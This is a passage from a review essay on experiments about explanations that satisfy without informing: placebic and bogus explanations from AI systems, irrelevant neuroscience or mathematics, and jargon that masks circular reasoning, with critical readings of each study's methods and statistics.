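*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) was the first study to try placebic explanations in a computer system. Its 30 participants used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. One group saw no explanations. A second saw empty ones, such as that the app asked for age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". A third learned that the app used these details to calculate figures such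 as body mass index and minimum calorie intake.

Nine of the ten people who saw empty explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with all ten who saw real explanations and two of the ten who saw none. Eight of those with empty explanations also felt they understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six of those with real ones. The app recommended salad for lunch. Four people in each group that saw explanations chose it, and nobody in the group that saw none did.

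Eiband and colleagues had ten people in each group and did not test the figures for significance. The supposedly empty explanations also had some content. In one, people read that they would get the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". This doesn't explain how the algorithm works, but it is a promise of a better result, and the people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother.

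Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, collected ratings from online workers and also tested what they had learned. The workers practised chess puzzles with a computer assistant, then solved new ones alone. For one move, the empty explanation was "This move is the most advantageous", which the workers already knew because the assistant recommended only the best moves. The informative explanation was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", meaning the pawn attacks both pieces at once.

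People who had read informative explanations scored higher on the test puzzles than people who had read empty ones (0.129 against 0.102, on a measure that rewards quick solutions with few moves). The groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were or how helpful they found the explanations, though helpfulness ratings were, if anything, higher for the empty ones. During practice, people with empty explanations scored significantly higher than people with none, but they lost that lead once the assistant's help stopped. The test scores exclude 163 of the 371 attempts, which the researchers discarded, including all the unfinished ones.

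The second experiment was larger and used a subject few people know well. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 Americans to choose when imaginary people should claim Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money over their lives. After each practice question, everyone saw the best ages. One group also read empty explanations, and another read informative ones, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to increase the monthly payments.

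On the test, people given informative explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for those given empty explanations and 2.87 for those given none. Satisfaction with the assistant was almost identical in the two groups given explanations. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that satisfaction ratings can't show whether an explanation is useful or empty.

Their questions support a narrower conclusion. Of the three statements that measured satisfaction with the assistant, two were about enjoying it or enjoying working with it, and only one was about its explanations. Another set of statements asked whether the explanations had helped people understand the scenarios and would help with future ones. The informative explanations scored slightly higher on this set, though the difference could easily be chance. People who made smaller errors also rated the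 explanations as more helpful (a correlation of −0.32 between error and rating), but this doesn't show that they could judge an explanation by reading it. They gave the ratings after the test, in which they had seen their error on every question, so they may have credited the assistant with their own good results.

### Bogus explanations

An explanation can also have plenty of content unrelated to how a system reached its answer. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, call such explanations bogus if they sound plausible. They asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last, then showed them a supposed AI system's predictions, which were right only half the time. Half of the participants also saw explanations that ChatGPT had written based on a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

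Seven of the 40 people who saw bogus explanations changed at least one answer to match the system, compared with ten of the 40 who saw only its predictions. This difference is too small to mean much, though it seems to contradict the nutrition study, where more people followed the advice when it came with empty explanations. On average, both groups switched in only 8% of the cases where the system disagreed with them. The group with explanations had also spent longer on their first guesses, made before they saw any explanation, and got more of them right, so they had less reason to change their minds.

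The same group reported slightly more trust in the system, although only 31 people across both groups answered the trust questionnaire. When Spillner and colleagues asked about the explanations, most of those who replied found them at least somewhat plausible. Nobody pointed out that some explanations mentioned things like the singer's delivery, even though the system was given only the artist's name, country and lyrics.

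### What makes emptiness easier to notice

The evidence that people examine a reason more closely when more is at stake still comes largely from the copying machine experiment. Eiband and colleagues deliberately chose a low-risk app to match the small request in that experiment, and proposed testing medical decisions later. The chess and pension experiments paid people for correct answers, but only during the test, when they no longer received explanations.

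People seem to consider a reason more closely when their attention is drawn to it. In a fourth study, Folkes gave 69 students instructions meant to make them think about the requests, and their answers suggested that they had considered the reasons closely. Rips's participants paid attention to an argument's structure because he asked them about it, but a person reading an app's advice has no such prompt.

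The effect of an empty explanation may also depend on whether people think it came from a human or a machine. Shymanski and colleagues recount that Bingjie Liu found empty explanations increased trust only when people thought they came from a human. Lee and colleagues similarly found that empty explanations made human moderators of online comments seem less biased, but not AI moderators. However, Pias and colleagues found that people agreed with an AI system more when it gave an empty explanation than when it gave none, so people do not always discount empty explanations from machines.

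People are also better at recognizing empty explanations when they can check them against something in front of them. Nourani and colleagues used heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly determined how a computer classified it. People's confidence differed clearly between meaningful and meaningless heatmaps, probably because anyone can see when the highlighted part has nothing to do with the object. Novices had no such way to check the pension explanations.

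Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with no explanation, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of being given an explanation. The chess experiment shows why both comparisons are needed. People did clearly better on the test puzzles after reading informative explanations than after reading empty ones, but not significantly better than with no explanation. Part of the apparent benefit of informative explanations may therefore have come from how badly people did after reading the empty ones.

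## Experiments that add irrelevant neuroscience, other science or mathematics

Adding a sentence about the brain to an explanation of human behaviour tends to make people rate the explanation higher, even when the sentence explains nothing. Psychologists call this the "seductive allure" of neuroscience, after the title of a 2008 paper. They have since looked for similar effects with brain scans, other sciences, equations and graphs. Unlike the empty explanations from computers, most of these additions are true and informative, but they are irrelevant to why the phenomenon happened.

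### The curse of knowledge

For *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Skolnick Weisberg and four colleagues described 18 psychological findings, including the "curse of knowledge". In the experiment behind that finding, people read facts that about half of the population knows and estimated how many others would know each one. They guessed too high when they knew the fact themselves. For example, someone who knew that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might say that 80% of people know it.

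The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The circular one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restated the experiment's finding. Each explanation came with or without a statement that brain scans trace the curse of knowledge to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge, giving four versions in a 2 × 2 design.

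*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts rated explanations from −3 to +3. All three groups rated good explanations above circular ones. Adding neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of circular explanations, but not the experts'. The experts rated good explanations lower when they contained neuroscience.

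Something other than expertise may have protected the experts. In *Critiquing a Classic* (2009), the blogger Neuroskeptic pointed out that they were also about seven years older on average, and that the groups may have differed in education and interests. Neuroskeptic admired the paper but worried that readers had accepted it too easily, because of "the allure of that which confirms what we already thought we knew". Neuroscience had added about 1 point on the seven-point scale, and Neuroskeptic saw no way to tell whether that was a lot or a little.

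### Controls for length and wording

The explanations with neuroscience were always longer, and people may have preferred them for their length. They also combined a psychological explanation with a neural one. Neuroskeptic therefore proposed a "double psychology" version, with extra psychology in place of the neuroscience.

Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, found another problem in the wording. In the circular explanation without neuroscience, a restatement of the finding came right after "because", so the circularity was obvious. In the version with neuroscience, the brain circuitry came after "because", and the restatement followed in a separate sentence, where it was easier to miss.

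In their own four experiments, with 385 students, they left the original explanation intact and added neuroscience at the end. They compared this with adding nothing and with adding sentences from other fields. For a finding about mentally rotating objects, for instance, the neuroscience sentence mentioned activity in the parietal and occipital lobes. The social science sentence said that industrialisation influences how people perceive complex objects, and the natural science sentence said that variation in a particular gene correlates with performance.

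In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) saw a weakness in this control, because social science might seem so out of place in some explanations that it lowers their ratings and makes neuroscience look better by comparison. They therefore lengthened the plain explanations with more psychology, much as Neuroskeptic had suggested, and shortened the explanations with neuroscience. More than 300 students and online workers rated long or short explanations, with or without neuroscience.

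The table shows how many points good explanations gained over circular ones, and how many points neuroscience added, on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Good over circular | Neuroscience over the alternative | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, experiment 1 | 0.70 | 0.88 | No addition |
| Experiment 2 | 0.80 | 0.48 | No addition |
| Experiment 2 | 0.80 | 0.31 | Social science |
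| Experiment 3 | 0.79 | 0.33 | Other natural science |
| Experiment 4 | 0.54 | 0.36 | Other natural science |
| Weisberg and colleagues, 2015, study 1 | 0.71 | 0.23 | Psychology only, equal length |

Adding neuroscience raised ratings in every comparison, so length cannot account for the whole effect. But it raised them most when the explanation without neuroscience was shorter, which suggests that length accounted for some of the original effect. In the 2015 study by Weisberg and colleagues, long explanations scored 0.22 points higher than short ones, about as much as neuroscience added.

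The wording may also have mattered. Weisberg and colleagues found little effect for one item that put the neuroscience in its own sentence, and some participants complained that the neuroscience seemed unconnected to the phenomenon. But Fernandez-Duque and colleagues always put the neuroscience in a separate sentence and still found clear effects, so the effect does not require awkward wording either.

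### Whether neuroscience hides circularity

In the 2008 study, irrelevant neuroscience mainly raised ratings of circular explanations, which suggested that it made people worse at telling good explanations from circular ones. In all four experiments by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, it raised ratings of both kinds by about the same amount, which looks more like a greater willingness to accept any explanation (acceptance bias).

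Weisberg and colleagues tested more directly whether people can tell good explanations from circular ones. They showed about 260 people one of each side by side, and people could choose the more satisfying one or say that the two were equal. They chose the good explanation 63.5% of the time when neither mentioned the brain, 72.0% when both did, and 51.7% when only the circular one did.

Weisberg and colleagues conclude that neuroscience can disguise a bad explanation. But if neuroscience hid the circularity, people should also have struggled when both explanations contained neuroscience, and they did at least as well as when neither did. It seems more likely that people gave extra credit for neuroscience on top of their view of the explanation, and that this misled them only when the circular explanation alone contained it. Their written reasons fit this interpretation. When they mentioned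 the brain, they counted it in the explanation's favour 84% of the time. One person thought an explanation more factual because "it is talking about brain parts and stuff", though another dismissed the frontal lobes as "mumbo jumbo".

Careful thinkers also seem to be swayed by irrelevant neuroscience. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues gave students logic problems and puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In three of the four experiments, students who did better on at least some of these tests were also somewhat better at telling good explanations from circular ones. They were about as susceptible to the neuroscience as the other students.

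### Why mentioning the brain helps

Irrelevant neuroscience seems to raise ratings of explanations even without technical vocabulary. In a third study, Weisberg and colleagues wrote some explanations with terms such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe", and others with plain phrases such as "brain scans" and "visual area". Both kinds had an average rating of 0.29, compared with −0.03 for explanations without neuroscience. The −0.03 came from participants in the earlier study, so that comparison is less secure than the one between jargon and plain language. Jargon could still matter in other explanations, for example if readers take an unfamiliar term to fill an explanatory gap.

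Neuroscience might instead benefit from its prestige. Students in the experiments by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues admired it more than any of the other eight disciplines they rated, and they admired the natural sciences more than the social sciences. If prestige explained the effect, sentences about genes or physics should have helped more than sentences about society. They helped by 0.20 points more in the third experiment but by 0.07 points less in the fourth. The neuroscience sentences were not better in general, either. When 39 other students judged the sentences on their own, as possible text for a journal or textbook, they gave the neuroscience an average of 4.57 out of 7 and the other natural science 5.03.

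A third possibility is that many people are naive dualists, who intuitively think of the mind as separate from the brain. Forstmann and Burgmer asked people to imagine a machine that could copy someone down to the last cell. They were more likely to expect the copy to have the person's scars than the person's memories. A dualist might find it surprising, and therefore impressive, that a mental event has a basis in the brain. But neither Fernandez-Duque and colleagues nor Hook and Farah found a link between dualist beliefs and susceptibility to neuroscience.

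Fernandez-Duque and colleagues prefer nearly the opposite idea, that people see the brain as the engine of the mind and so as the best explanation of anything mental. This would explain why neuroscience impressed people more than genetics and physics did. But as they acknowledge, the lack of a link with dualism also counts against their idea, because if it were right, committed dualists should be less impressed by neuroscience than other people are.

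### A preference for more basic sciences

Psychology may also be just one case of a wider preference for reductive explanations, which explain something by its smaller parts or more basic processes. For example, a chemist might explain how a molecule behaves by describing its atoms. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested this idea in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*. They used six fields, ordered from social science down through psychology, neuroscience, biology and chemistry to physics. Some explanations stayed within their own field, while others included irrelevant material from the next field down. For physics, the lowest field, the irrelevant material was about smaller particles or more fundamental forces. The versions for each phenomenon differed in length by at most four words.

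The 259 participants gave the reductive explanations an average rating of 1.26, compared with 1.04 for the others. Within individual sciences, the difference was statistically significant only in psychology and marginal in physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience. In social science, the reductive explanations, which drew on psychology, scored lower than the others (0.90 against 1.13). Hopkins and colleagues suspect that this is because people think poorly of psychology as a science. The difference between good and bad explanations was much larger, with averages of 1.76 and 0.53.

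One of their biology items shows how hard it is to write an irrelevant sentence. Male anole lizards bob their heads to attract females, but also do it when only other males are around. The good explanation was that the males are defending their territory and that bobbing is a sign of aggression. The bad one was that they are looking for mates and that bobbing is common in the mating season. The reductive versions of both ended with a sentence linking aggressive behaviour to testosterone. In the bad explanation, this was the only mention of aggression, so it hinted at the right answer. Experts in each field had confirmed that the bad explanations explained nothing, but a reader could reasonably find this one better with the extra sentence.

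If people do prefer reductive explanations, they don't seem to want the most basic science available. In experiments by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, adding genetics or biochemistry did little to make psychological explanations more appealing. When Weisberg and colleagues asked people in 2018 which methods would help to investigate various phenomena, people mostly chose methods from the phenomenon's own field or the one just below it. They were especially likely to pair psychology with neuroscience.

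The wider preference has also been hard to reproduce. In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) ran three preregistered online experiments with materials similar, and sometimes identical, to the original ones and found no effect. They suggest that the effect may be weaker than researchers had thought or may be changing over time. In an earlier conference summary, *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes*, Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues (2023) reported that neither politically charged topics nor participants' politics made a difference.

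FORRT's catalogue entry *The seductive allure is a reductive allure* lists another failed replication, from a collection of student projects. This replication is less informative because it also did not clearly find that people preferred good explanations to bad ones (p = .062). That difference is large, so an experiment that can barely detect it would probably miss a small one.

### Brain images

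Many people assume that neuroscience is persuasive because of its pictures. The main evidence for this is another 2008 paper, *Seeing is Believing*, in which McCabe and Castel gave students short articles about brain research. One article reported that watching television and doing arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe, and concluded that television could improve people's mathematical ability. Students rated the articles' scientific reasoning higher when they came with a brain image than with a bar chart or no picture.

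However, the bar chart showed only the total activity in the temporal lobe, while the brain image showed which parts of it were active. The image was therefore better evidence for the article's argument, which depended on television and arithmetic using the same part of the brain. Readers could have rated the article higher because they had looked at the image carefully rather than because it dazzled them.

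Later experiments mostly failed to find the effect. Hook and Farah paired descriptions of invented studies with a brain image or a bar chart, and the image made little difference. Michael et al. (2013) combined McCabe and Castel's data with ten new experiments, which used the same materials and had almost 2,000 participants. They concluded that a brain image has little to no influence on whether people agree with an article.

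These articles were already about the brain, so the image may have added little. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues instead used explanations of psychological findings in their first experiment. A sentence of neuroscience raised ratings by 0.88 points, and a brain image beneath it added 0.05 more. They did not test an image without the sentence, so the experiment doesn't show whether an image alone would have the same effect as the sentence.

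### Meaningless mathematics and trivial graphs

Kimmo Eriksson's *The nonsense math effect* (2012) tested whether mathematics can impress people who do not understand it. Eriksson showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one from anthropology and one from sociology. One of the abstracts had an extra sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper. People tended to rate the research higher when its abstract included the equation, but those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not.

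Weisberg and colleagues treat this as closely related to the seductive allure effect, but the participants judged research rather than explanations. Someone who cannot follow an equation may take it as a sign that the researchers were rigorous. Equations might even be an informative sign of rigor in published papers, as long as researchers don't add them just to impress.

In *Blinded with Science*, Tal and Wansink reported a similar effect for graphs. People read about a new medicine, and some also saw a simple graph that only repeated the text. Those who saw the graph were more likely to believe that the medicine worked. Dragicevic and Jansen (2018) repeated the experiment four times with 623 people in total. The graph was no more persuasive than the text alone, and sometimes less so, though it did seem to help people understand the figures very slightly.

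### How large the effect is

The effect of neuroscience has held up better than the effects of brain images and graphs. In *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy*, Bennett and McLaughlin (2023) did a meta-analysis of 60 experiments from 28 publications, with about 13,800 participants. They found a highly statistically significant effect that varied a good deal between experiments. They describe the effects as typically small or moderate, and say that neuroscience does not improve people's understanding.

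The effect was stronger for text than for brain images. It was also stronger in within-subject experiments than in between-subject ones, so it may be less of a concern for someone who reads a single article. Neuroscience increased people's satisfaction and sense of understanding more than it affected jury verdicts or how convincing people found the material.

People's existing opinions may matter more when they care about the subject. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, had 150 Americans read about an invented study in which violent offenders watched a video of an execution before a brain scan. The article said either that the scans showed that the death penalty deters crime or that they did not. Supporters of the death penalty rated the study higher when it found a deterrent effect, and opponents rated it higher when it didn't. A second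 experiment, on abortion, found the same pattern. Every article contained neuroscience, so the experiments cannot show how much it added, but they show that brain scans don't simply override what people already believe.

In one large classroom experiment, neuroscience did more harm than good. Väth and colleagues gave 887 German biology and biochemistry students one version each of the curse of knowledge explanation, over lectures held between 2008 and 2022. On a scale from −2 to +2, the average ratings were as follows:

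| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Circular explanation | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Adding neuroscience lowered the rating of the good explanation by 0.55 points and barely changed that of the circular one. These students knew more science than most novices and saw only one of the original 18 topics, so the result does not overturn the wider finding. A smaller experiment could have been misleading, because the ratings varied widely from one year's class to the next and the pattern became clear only after about 400 students had taken part.

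Väth and colleagues then used all 18 topics in an online study of 430 people, whose training ranged from no high school diploma to a professorship in neuroscience or a related field. Adding neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise, and the most expert participants rated circular explanations lower when they contained neuroscience. This supports the 2008 finding about experts, although here too, people who become neuroscientists differ from other people in more than their training.

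Good explanations scored higher in this study whether or not they contained neuroscience, as they had in nearly every other experiment. The allure of neuroscience is therefore real but modest, and people still notice quality, though not very sharply. In the online study, good explanations averaged 0.89, while even circular ones averaged above the midpoint of the scale, at 0.20. Ratings varied about as much between topics as between good and circular explanations.

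More expert participants were no better at telling the two apart, and some people with years in academia rated circular explanations 2 or 3 out of 3. By contrast, in a 2019 study that Väth and colleagues cite, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor found that experts rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66. Expertise can evidently help people recognise a bad explanation, but it does not always do so.

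## Experiments that add jargon to poor and complete explanations

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether jargon makes explanations more satisfying. In some, technical terms did so even when readers could not know what the terms meant, while in others they put readers off. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings as much in plain words as in technical ones, which might suggest that jargon itself has little effect. Nine experiments by Cruz and Lombrozo, with 6,698 participants in all, explain much of this disagreement, because jargon made explanations more satisfying mainly when the explanations were otherwise poor.

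### Why earlier studies disagreed

*Scientific jargon can be ‘satisfying’ — but misleading* (Rogers and Shulman, 2025) describes a familiar dilemma for scientists who write for the public. Technical language sounds precise and authoritative, but simpler language is clearer.

Researchers in science communication have mostly argued against jargon. Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019), in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, gave 650 Americans short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting. Some read versions with ten technical terms per paragraph, and others read versions of the same length in simpler words. Average fluency, or how easily people felt they processed the text, was 4.57 out of 7 with jargon and 5.27 without it. Letting readers move the cursor over a term to see its definition made no detectable difference. However, one of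 the statements used to measure fluency was "A lot of the terms felt familiar to me", and a text full of jargon will score badly on that almost by definition.

Cruz and Lombrozo noticed that researchers who found benefits from jargon had usually added it to poor explanations and asked how satisfying the result was. Researchers who found harm had usually compared versions of fairly complete texts that used either jargon or plain words, and asked how comprehensible they were. Any of these differences could have produced the conflicting results.

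### Explaining by naming

In a play by Molière, a candidate for a medical degree explains that opium makes people sleep because it contains a "dormitive virtue", and the doctors applaud. The joke is that a dormitive virtue is just a power to make people sleep. In *The explanatory effect of a label*, Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) tested whether ordinary readers also think explanations like this are good.

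In one story, Randy takes an expensive painting from his office after a co-worker jokes that he should. Some participants read that he did it because he has a tendency to imitate people and obey commands. Others read the same explanation, except that it named this tendency "Depathapy". The researchers had made up the word and used it for four quite different kinds of odd behaviour. Even so, the 160 participants rated the explanation 4.40 out of 7 on average with the name and 3.40 without it.

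The name might have worked only by making the tendency sound like a condition, so a second experiment, also with 160 people, called the tendency a "condition". The name still added 0.81 points. In a third experiment, both versions mentioned a condition that *causes* the tendency, and the name no longer made a significant difference. (The paper's table gives the unnamed version an average of 3.74, but the reported tests fit a figure of about 4.3, so the table probably contains an error.) Giffin and colleagues conclude that a name leads people to infer a hidden cause, and that it adds nothing once the explanation mentions a cause. Readers apparently did not need to know what the cause was, since "a condition that causes a tendency" doesn't identify it.

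Aslanov, Sudorgina and Kotov (2022), in a paper also called *The Explanatory Effect of a Label*, repeated the first experiment with 314 Russian participants. The name again made the explanation more satisfying, but it did not make people more likely to think that everyone with the tendency shared a common cause, which weakens the evidence for the hidden-cause account. Aslanov and his colleagues suggest that the name marks the behaviour as an illness, and that readers then apply what they already know about illnesses. The two accounts are compatible, because people expect illnesses to have causes. In a second experiment, 133 students recalled the story a week later. Those who had read the name tended to forget it and write words like "disease" or "kleptomania" instead. By then, the name's effect on satisfaction was no longer statistically significant.

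According to *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?*, laypeople and mental health professionals both think diagnostic labels explain more when the labels are in common use, even if the explanation is circular. Common use cannot be the only reason labels seem to explain something, because nobody uses "Depathapy", although readers may have assumed that doctors did.

### Candy that sparks when crushed

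Some hard candy gives off flashes of light when crushed. Cruz and Lombrozo's circular explanation was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". A second version kept this wording and added that charged leptons collide and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. A third replaced plain words with the technical terms, which kept it about as long as the first.

Study 1A used circular explanations like this one. Study 1B used minimal explanations, which gave part of a mechanism. Study 1C used complete explanations. In the one for candy, crushing the sugar produces static electricity, and the discharges release energy that the candy absorbs and re-emits as visible light. The other two topics were "wine diamonds", crystals that form in wine, and a link between scented candles and bladder cancer. Each participant read one explanation of each phenomenon, with a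 different treatment of jargon in each.

The table shows the average rating of the plain version on a seven-point scale and how much adding jargon changed that rating. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant.

| | Plain version | Jargon added | Jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Satisfaction** | | | |
| Circular (1A) | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 |
| Minimal (1B) | 3.91 | −0.02* | −0.31 |
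| Complete (1C) | 4.40 | −0.08* | −0.39 |
| **Comprehensibility** | | | |
| Circular (1A) | 4.25 | −0.10* | −0.48 |
| Minimal (1B) | 4.82 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete (1C) | 5.23 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

So both groups of earlier researchers were right about the texts they had studied. Jargon made circular explanations more satisfying. Adding it to better explanations did not make them more satisfying, and replacing plain words with it made them less so. Jargon also made nearly all the explanations harder to follow.

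Even with added jargon, circular explanations averaged only about 3.5, lower than minimal explanations without it. But the difference between complete and circular explanations fell from 1.59 points without jargon to 0.83 with it. Different people rated the two kinds, so the comparison is rough, but jargon seems to make people distinguish less between complete and circular explanations. By contrast, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of good and circular explanations about equally in the experiments by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues.

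Length may account for part of the rise, because adding jargon lengthened the circular explanations from 10 to 15 words to 20 to 22. But jargon also raised ratings by 0.40 points when the length stayed the same, so length cannot account for all of the rise.

The small number of topics is a bigger worry. The later studies added only two to the original three, one on food waste and one on cities and climate change. In Study 1A, average satisfaction varied between topics with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, not much less than the effect of jargon. The statistical models allowed for these differences but assumed that jargon had the same effect for every topic, so the narrow margins of error around 0.68 are a poor guide to its effect for a new topic. Some of the circular explanations were also not entirely circular. The one about candles mentioned changes in how bladder cells replicate,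 which is a small step towards explaining cancer.

### Filling the gap with a word

Cruz and Lombrozo think readers notice when a circular explanation is missing a step and assume that an unfamiliar term supplies it. A reader who reads that candles change "base excision repair" in bladder cells may not know the term, but can suppose it connects the candles to the cancer. A complete explanation has no obvious missing step for jargon to supply.

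In Study 2A, 1,014 people read either two circular or two complete explanations, one with added jargon and one without. They rated their satisfaction with each explanation and how far it had gaps, meaning missing information they would need for a complete explanation. Jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.80 points and did not detectably change satisfaction with complete ones. It also made circular explanations seem to have fewer gaps, and this effect was weaker for complete ones.

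The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another measured variable. For circular explanations, 0.48 points of the rise in satisfaction went through perceived gaps, and 0.37 did not. This fits the gap-filling account but can't establish it, because the same people gave both ratings, one right after the other. Some might have reported fewer gaps because they liked the explanation.

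Readers took jargon as a sign that the writer was an expert, whether the explanation was circular or complete. Since jargon did not make complete explanations more satisfying, inferred expertise cannot by itself explain why it made circular ones more satisfying. Inferred expertise could still contribute, because jargon raised the writer's apparent expertise more when the explanation was circular.

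Readers might also have learned something from the terms. For instance, "repair" suggests that something in the cell is damaged. In Study 2B, Cruz and Lombrozo ruled this out by rearranging the letters, so that food waste in landfills underwent "dryholysis and egenacidosis" instead of hydrolysis and acidogenesis. The 509 participants still found circular explanations with these words more satisfying than those without them, and perceived gaps in the explanations accounted for the whole effect.

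Study 2C, the experiment with social media posts, also used invented words, such as "bensatonicity". Participants rated only one post, but they first saw two others, one with jargon and one without, partly to make them more sensitive to jargon. This made the experiment slightly less like ordinary reading than the social media format suggests.

The effect also got smaller as the controls got stricter. Based on the mediation figures, jargon added about 0.85 points in Study 2A, 0.4 in Study 2B and 0.3 in Study 2C, where posts with and without jargon were almost equally long. Some of the appeal of real terms may therefore come from their content or the extra length, but this evidence is only suggestive because the experiments differed in other ways.

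### Two ways to expose the gap

If jargon works by hiding a gap, making readers look for the missing step should weaken jargon's effect. In Study 3A, 1,026 people rated an explanation, spent at least 30 seconds answering a question about it, and rated it again. Only the complete explanations contained the answer. For example, people who had read about candles were asked, "How do dangerous chemicals induce changes in cell replication?"

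Afterwards, jargon still made circular explanations more satisfying, but its advantage had shrunk by 0.41 points, from roughly 0.95 to 0.55. About half of this change came from lower ratings of the explanations with jargon, and the rest from slightly higher ratings of the plain ones. Those ratings may have risen because the question itself revealed that dangerous chemicals were involved, which the plain circular explanation had not mentioned. For complete explanations, the effect of jargon on satisfaction did not change significantly.

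In Study 3B, 512 people rated four circular explanations, two of which contained jargon, and then wrote their own explanation of each phenomenon. Writing lowered their satisfaction with the explanations that contained jargon by 0.42 points and raised their satisfaction with the others by 0.13. This cut the advantage of jargon by about half, from about 1.1 points to just over 0.5, much as the follow-up question had.

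People also predicted how good others would find their own explanations. Before writing, they expected to do about 0.8 points better on topics they had read about with jargon. After writing, the difference fell to about 0.2 points.

Neither study had a group that simply rated the explanations twice, so some of the change could be due to time passing. This matters more for Study 3B, where people read all four explanations before they wrote anything and may have partly forgotten the technical terms. In Study 3A, the complete explanations provide a partial comparison.

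### Guessing what other readers will think

When participants in Study 3B wrote their own explanations, they usually did not repeat the jargon they had read. Cruz and Lombrozo excluded anyone who had refused to answer, referred to the original explanation, or apparently copied from the internet or a language model, which left 374 people. Of the explanations these people wrote after reading jargon, 22.3% contained any.

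In Study 4, 421 new participants rated the explanations that earlier participants had written. Explanations that kept the jargon scored 0.92 points higher than those based on plain texts, but explanations that left it out did not score significantly higher.

Before collecting the data, Cruz and Lombrozo preregistered a prediction that people who had read jargon would overestimate how well others would rate their own explanations. Instead, people underestimated their ratings whether or not they had read jargon.

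The researchers then ran unplanned, exploratory analyses of the correlation between the ratings people expected and the ratings they got. Among people who read jargon that was later removed, the correlation was 0.06 before they wrote, too weak to distinguish from chance, and 0.16 afterwards. For plain texts, it rose from 0.15 to 0.30. For explanations that kept the jargon, it went from 0.16 to 0.21, a change that could be due to chance.

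Cruz and Lombrozo conclude that people who lost the jargon were uniquely poor at predicting their ratings until they had tried to explain, but the evidence that they were unique is weak. By a simple test, the correlation of 0.06 does not differ significantly from either 0.15 or 0.16, and all three correlations are low. The match between predicted and actual ratings, which Cruz and Lombrozo call calibration, measures how well people anticipated other laypeople's opinions. Study 4 showed that those laypeople preferred jargon, so someone could predict their ratings perfectly and still get the science wrong.

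### Whether the readers are being reasonable

Cruz and Lombrozo describe people's satisfaction with jargon-filled circular explanations as inflated but not necessarily irrational, since a term can stand for an expert's knowledge. In Studies 1A to 1C, jargon also made people more eager to consult an expert before deciding whether an explanation was true, which is sensible for someone who can't check it.

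The invented words are a hard case for this defence, because no expert knows what "dryholysis" is. But the readers had no way to tell, and most unfamiliar terms in real science writing do mean something. A chemist who saw "hydrolysis" could work out some of the missing steps, so a reader who thinks that the term narrows the gap is partly right, though the same reasoning about "dryholysis" would be wrong. Trusting unfamiliar terms in this way is reasonable as long as writers mostly use them honestly, but a writer who doesn't can easily mislead readers.

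The defence also justifies only some of what readers did. Readers who believe that an expert could supply the missing step have a reason to trust the explanation, or to ask for that step. But after reading jargon, people in Study 3B expected to explain the phenomenon better themselves, which that belief doesn't justify. They seem to have treated some of the expert's knowledge as their own.

The evidence is also mixed on whether jargon reliably leads people to consult experts. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers translated technical terms in medical texts into familiar words. Readers became more confident in their own judgment and less interested in asking an expert. But *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* concludes that avoiding jargon does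 not necessarily make people overrate their judgment and can even increase their trust in scientists.

*The Message or the Messenger* reports three mock-jury studies in which jurors who found an expert's explanation more satisfying were more likely to reach a verdict in line with the testimony. In the third study, the researchers made the explanation more satisfying without materially changing its content. Jurors then credited the witness with more expertise, which predicted their verdicts. Cruz and Lombrozo did not measure decisions like these, so we don't yet know whether jargon alone could sway a verdict.

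## Choices between simpler and more complex explanations

People choosing between two explanations of the same facts tend to prefer the one with fewer causes, sometimes even when it is much less likely to be true. Psychologists can measure this preference by inventing diseases, symptoms and frequencies, so they can calculate how probable each explanation is. Simplicity can be a good reason to prefer an explanation, unlike the inclusion of irrelevant neuroscience, so researchers also have to work out how much weight it deserves.

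### Why simpler explanations are often more probable

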